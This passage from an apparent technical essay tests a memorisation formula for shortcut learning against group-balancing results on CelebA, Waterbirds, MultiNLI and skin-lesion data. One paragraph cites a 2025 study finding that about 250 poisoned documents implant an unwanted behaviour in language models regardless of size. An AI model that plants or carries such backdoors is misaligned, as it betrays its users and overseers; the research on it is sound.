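These results fit the earlier account of memorising. A large model that uses the intended inputs has to memorise about 16% of the data, or 480 examples. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise 300 if 10% of the examples break the shortcut and 1,500 if 50% do, so the shortcut requires less memorising only at 10%. But because both datasets had 3,000 examples, a critical count of counterexamples between 300 and 1,500 would explain the change equally well.

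The experiments on photographs do change the total. For the blond-hair task in CelebA, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 162,770 training images, made up of 1,387 blond men, 22,880 blond women, 66,874 other men and 71,629 other women. The shortcut can't be gender alone, because only 24% of the women are blond and a classifier that used only gender would call everybody non-blond. A more plausible shortcut is to use hair but require much stronger evidence to call a man blond than a woman, and the 1,387 blond men are the examples that contradict it.

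Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on all the images, weighting the four groups equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group error rose above 60%. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every width. With them, the same 1,387 counterexamples were therefore enough for the narrowest network but too few for the wide ones. The simple formula can explain this only if the networks have different complexity gaps.

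They then kept all the images of blond men and discarded images at random from the other groups until all four were the same size. This left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The average error was about the same as that of the narrowest network trained on the full set, which was 11.3%.

The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model, a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. When trained on all the images, large versions had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, while the best small version had an error of 26.6%. Large versions trained on a balanced subset did about as well as that small version, or better.

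### The size of the log n effect

Balancing the groups in CelebA reduces the dataset from 162,770 images to 5,548, and log n from 12.0 to 8.6. If the complexity gap Δλ and the loss gap δ stay the same, the critical count falls by only 28%. On Waterbirds, where balancing leaves 56 images per group, the critical count falls by 36% under the same assumption, but balancing also discards 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which is more than half of all the counterexamples.

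| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 162,770 → 5,548 | 4,795 → 224 |
| Breaking examples, m | 1,387 → 1,387 | 240 → 112 |
| Share of breaking examples | 0.9% → 25% | 5% → 50% |
| Change in the critical count, m* | −28% | −36% |
| Change in m/m* | +39% | −27% |

The simple formula can account for the improvement on CelebA only if the critical count was between 1,387 and about 1,930 before balancing. With δ = 4.6, the complexity gap must then be between about 530 and 740. Nobody has measured either quantity for these networks, but the relative width of these ranges depends only on the values of log n before and after balancing. The constant terms that the formula omits could widen the ranges somewhat. For the flattest minimum in the earlier table, including the constant term would make the critical count fall by 40% instead of 28%.

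The formula predicts the wrong direction of change on Waterbirds. Balancing the groups removes breaking examples faster than it lowers the number needed, so the shortcut should have become more probable, but worst-group error fell. The formula conflicts even more with the results that Sagawa and colleagues got by reweighting the full datasets. They gave all four groups equal total weight, so the blond men in CelebA together counted as much as 40,700 ordinary examples, and the posterior should have favoured the intended solution unless Δλ was greater than about 15,600.

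A critical share explains the improvement much more easily. If the intended solution has a loss δ′ nats higher than the shortcut's on each ordinary example, discarding ordinary examples removes most of the shortcut's advantage. For CelebA without weights, with δ still 4.6 and Δλ still 20, the shortcut is favored on the full dataset but not on the balanced one for any δ′ between 0.04 and 1.5 nats. At the lower end, the intended solution gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the shortcut gives it 99%, which is a small difference for photographs where lighting can make hair look fairer or darker.

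Balancing changes both the share of breaking examples and the share of each label. Blond people make up 15% of the full CelebA training set and 50% of the balanced one. A network trained on few blond people of either sex may predict "blond" too rarely, and equalising the labels would help correct this even if gender played no part. To separate the two effects, one could discard only non-blond people, in equal numbers of each sex, until the labels were balanced, and compare the result with full balancing.

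The share of counterexamples needed also varies by training method. Chatterji and colleagues collected published worst-group accuracies for training on balanced subsets and for the best competing methods, many of which use all the data and give more weight to rare or difficult examples.

| Dataset | Balanced subset | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 89.1% | 87.6% |
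| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.9% | 78.0% |

On the first three datasets, the other methods kept every example and did about as well as balancing, so they overcame the shortcut at the original share of counterexamples. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is that negation words suggest a contradiction, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy by nine points. A balanced subset keeps only about 9,100 of the 206,000 training examples. That may be too few to learn how sentences relate to each other, which is harder than recognising hair colour and presumably has a larger Δλ. If so, the total number of examples matters as well as the share, as it may have with the coloured digits.

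Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents could implant an unwanted behaviour in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. This setting is very different from CelebA or Waterbirds, where most additional ordinary images support the shortcut. Clean documents are rarely relevant to the implanted behaviour, so adding more of them need not weaken it.

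### Groups that differ in more than the shortcut

The formula uses worst-group accuracy as a sign of which solution the network has learned. Sagawa and colleagues simulated groups that were identical except for the shortcut feature, but they note that groups in real datasets can differ in other ways, such as in how many labels are wrong. In the ISIC data that Rolf and colleagues used, 31% of the lesions from patients aged 55 and over are malignant, compared with 8% from younger patients. Different exponents for the two groups could therefore reflect how common cancer is at different ages, or how hard it is to recognise, as much as how many images each group has.

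Wrong labels affect the smallest group most. If annotators had marked 0.5% of CelebA's non-blond men as blond, about 330 of the 1,387 images labelled as blond men would be wrong, almost a quarter, leaving about 1,050 real counterexamples. If the test labels were wrong at the same rate, a network that judged hair colour perfectly would score only about 76% on that group, and adding more images with equally unreliable labels would not raise the score.
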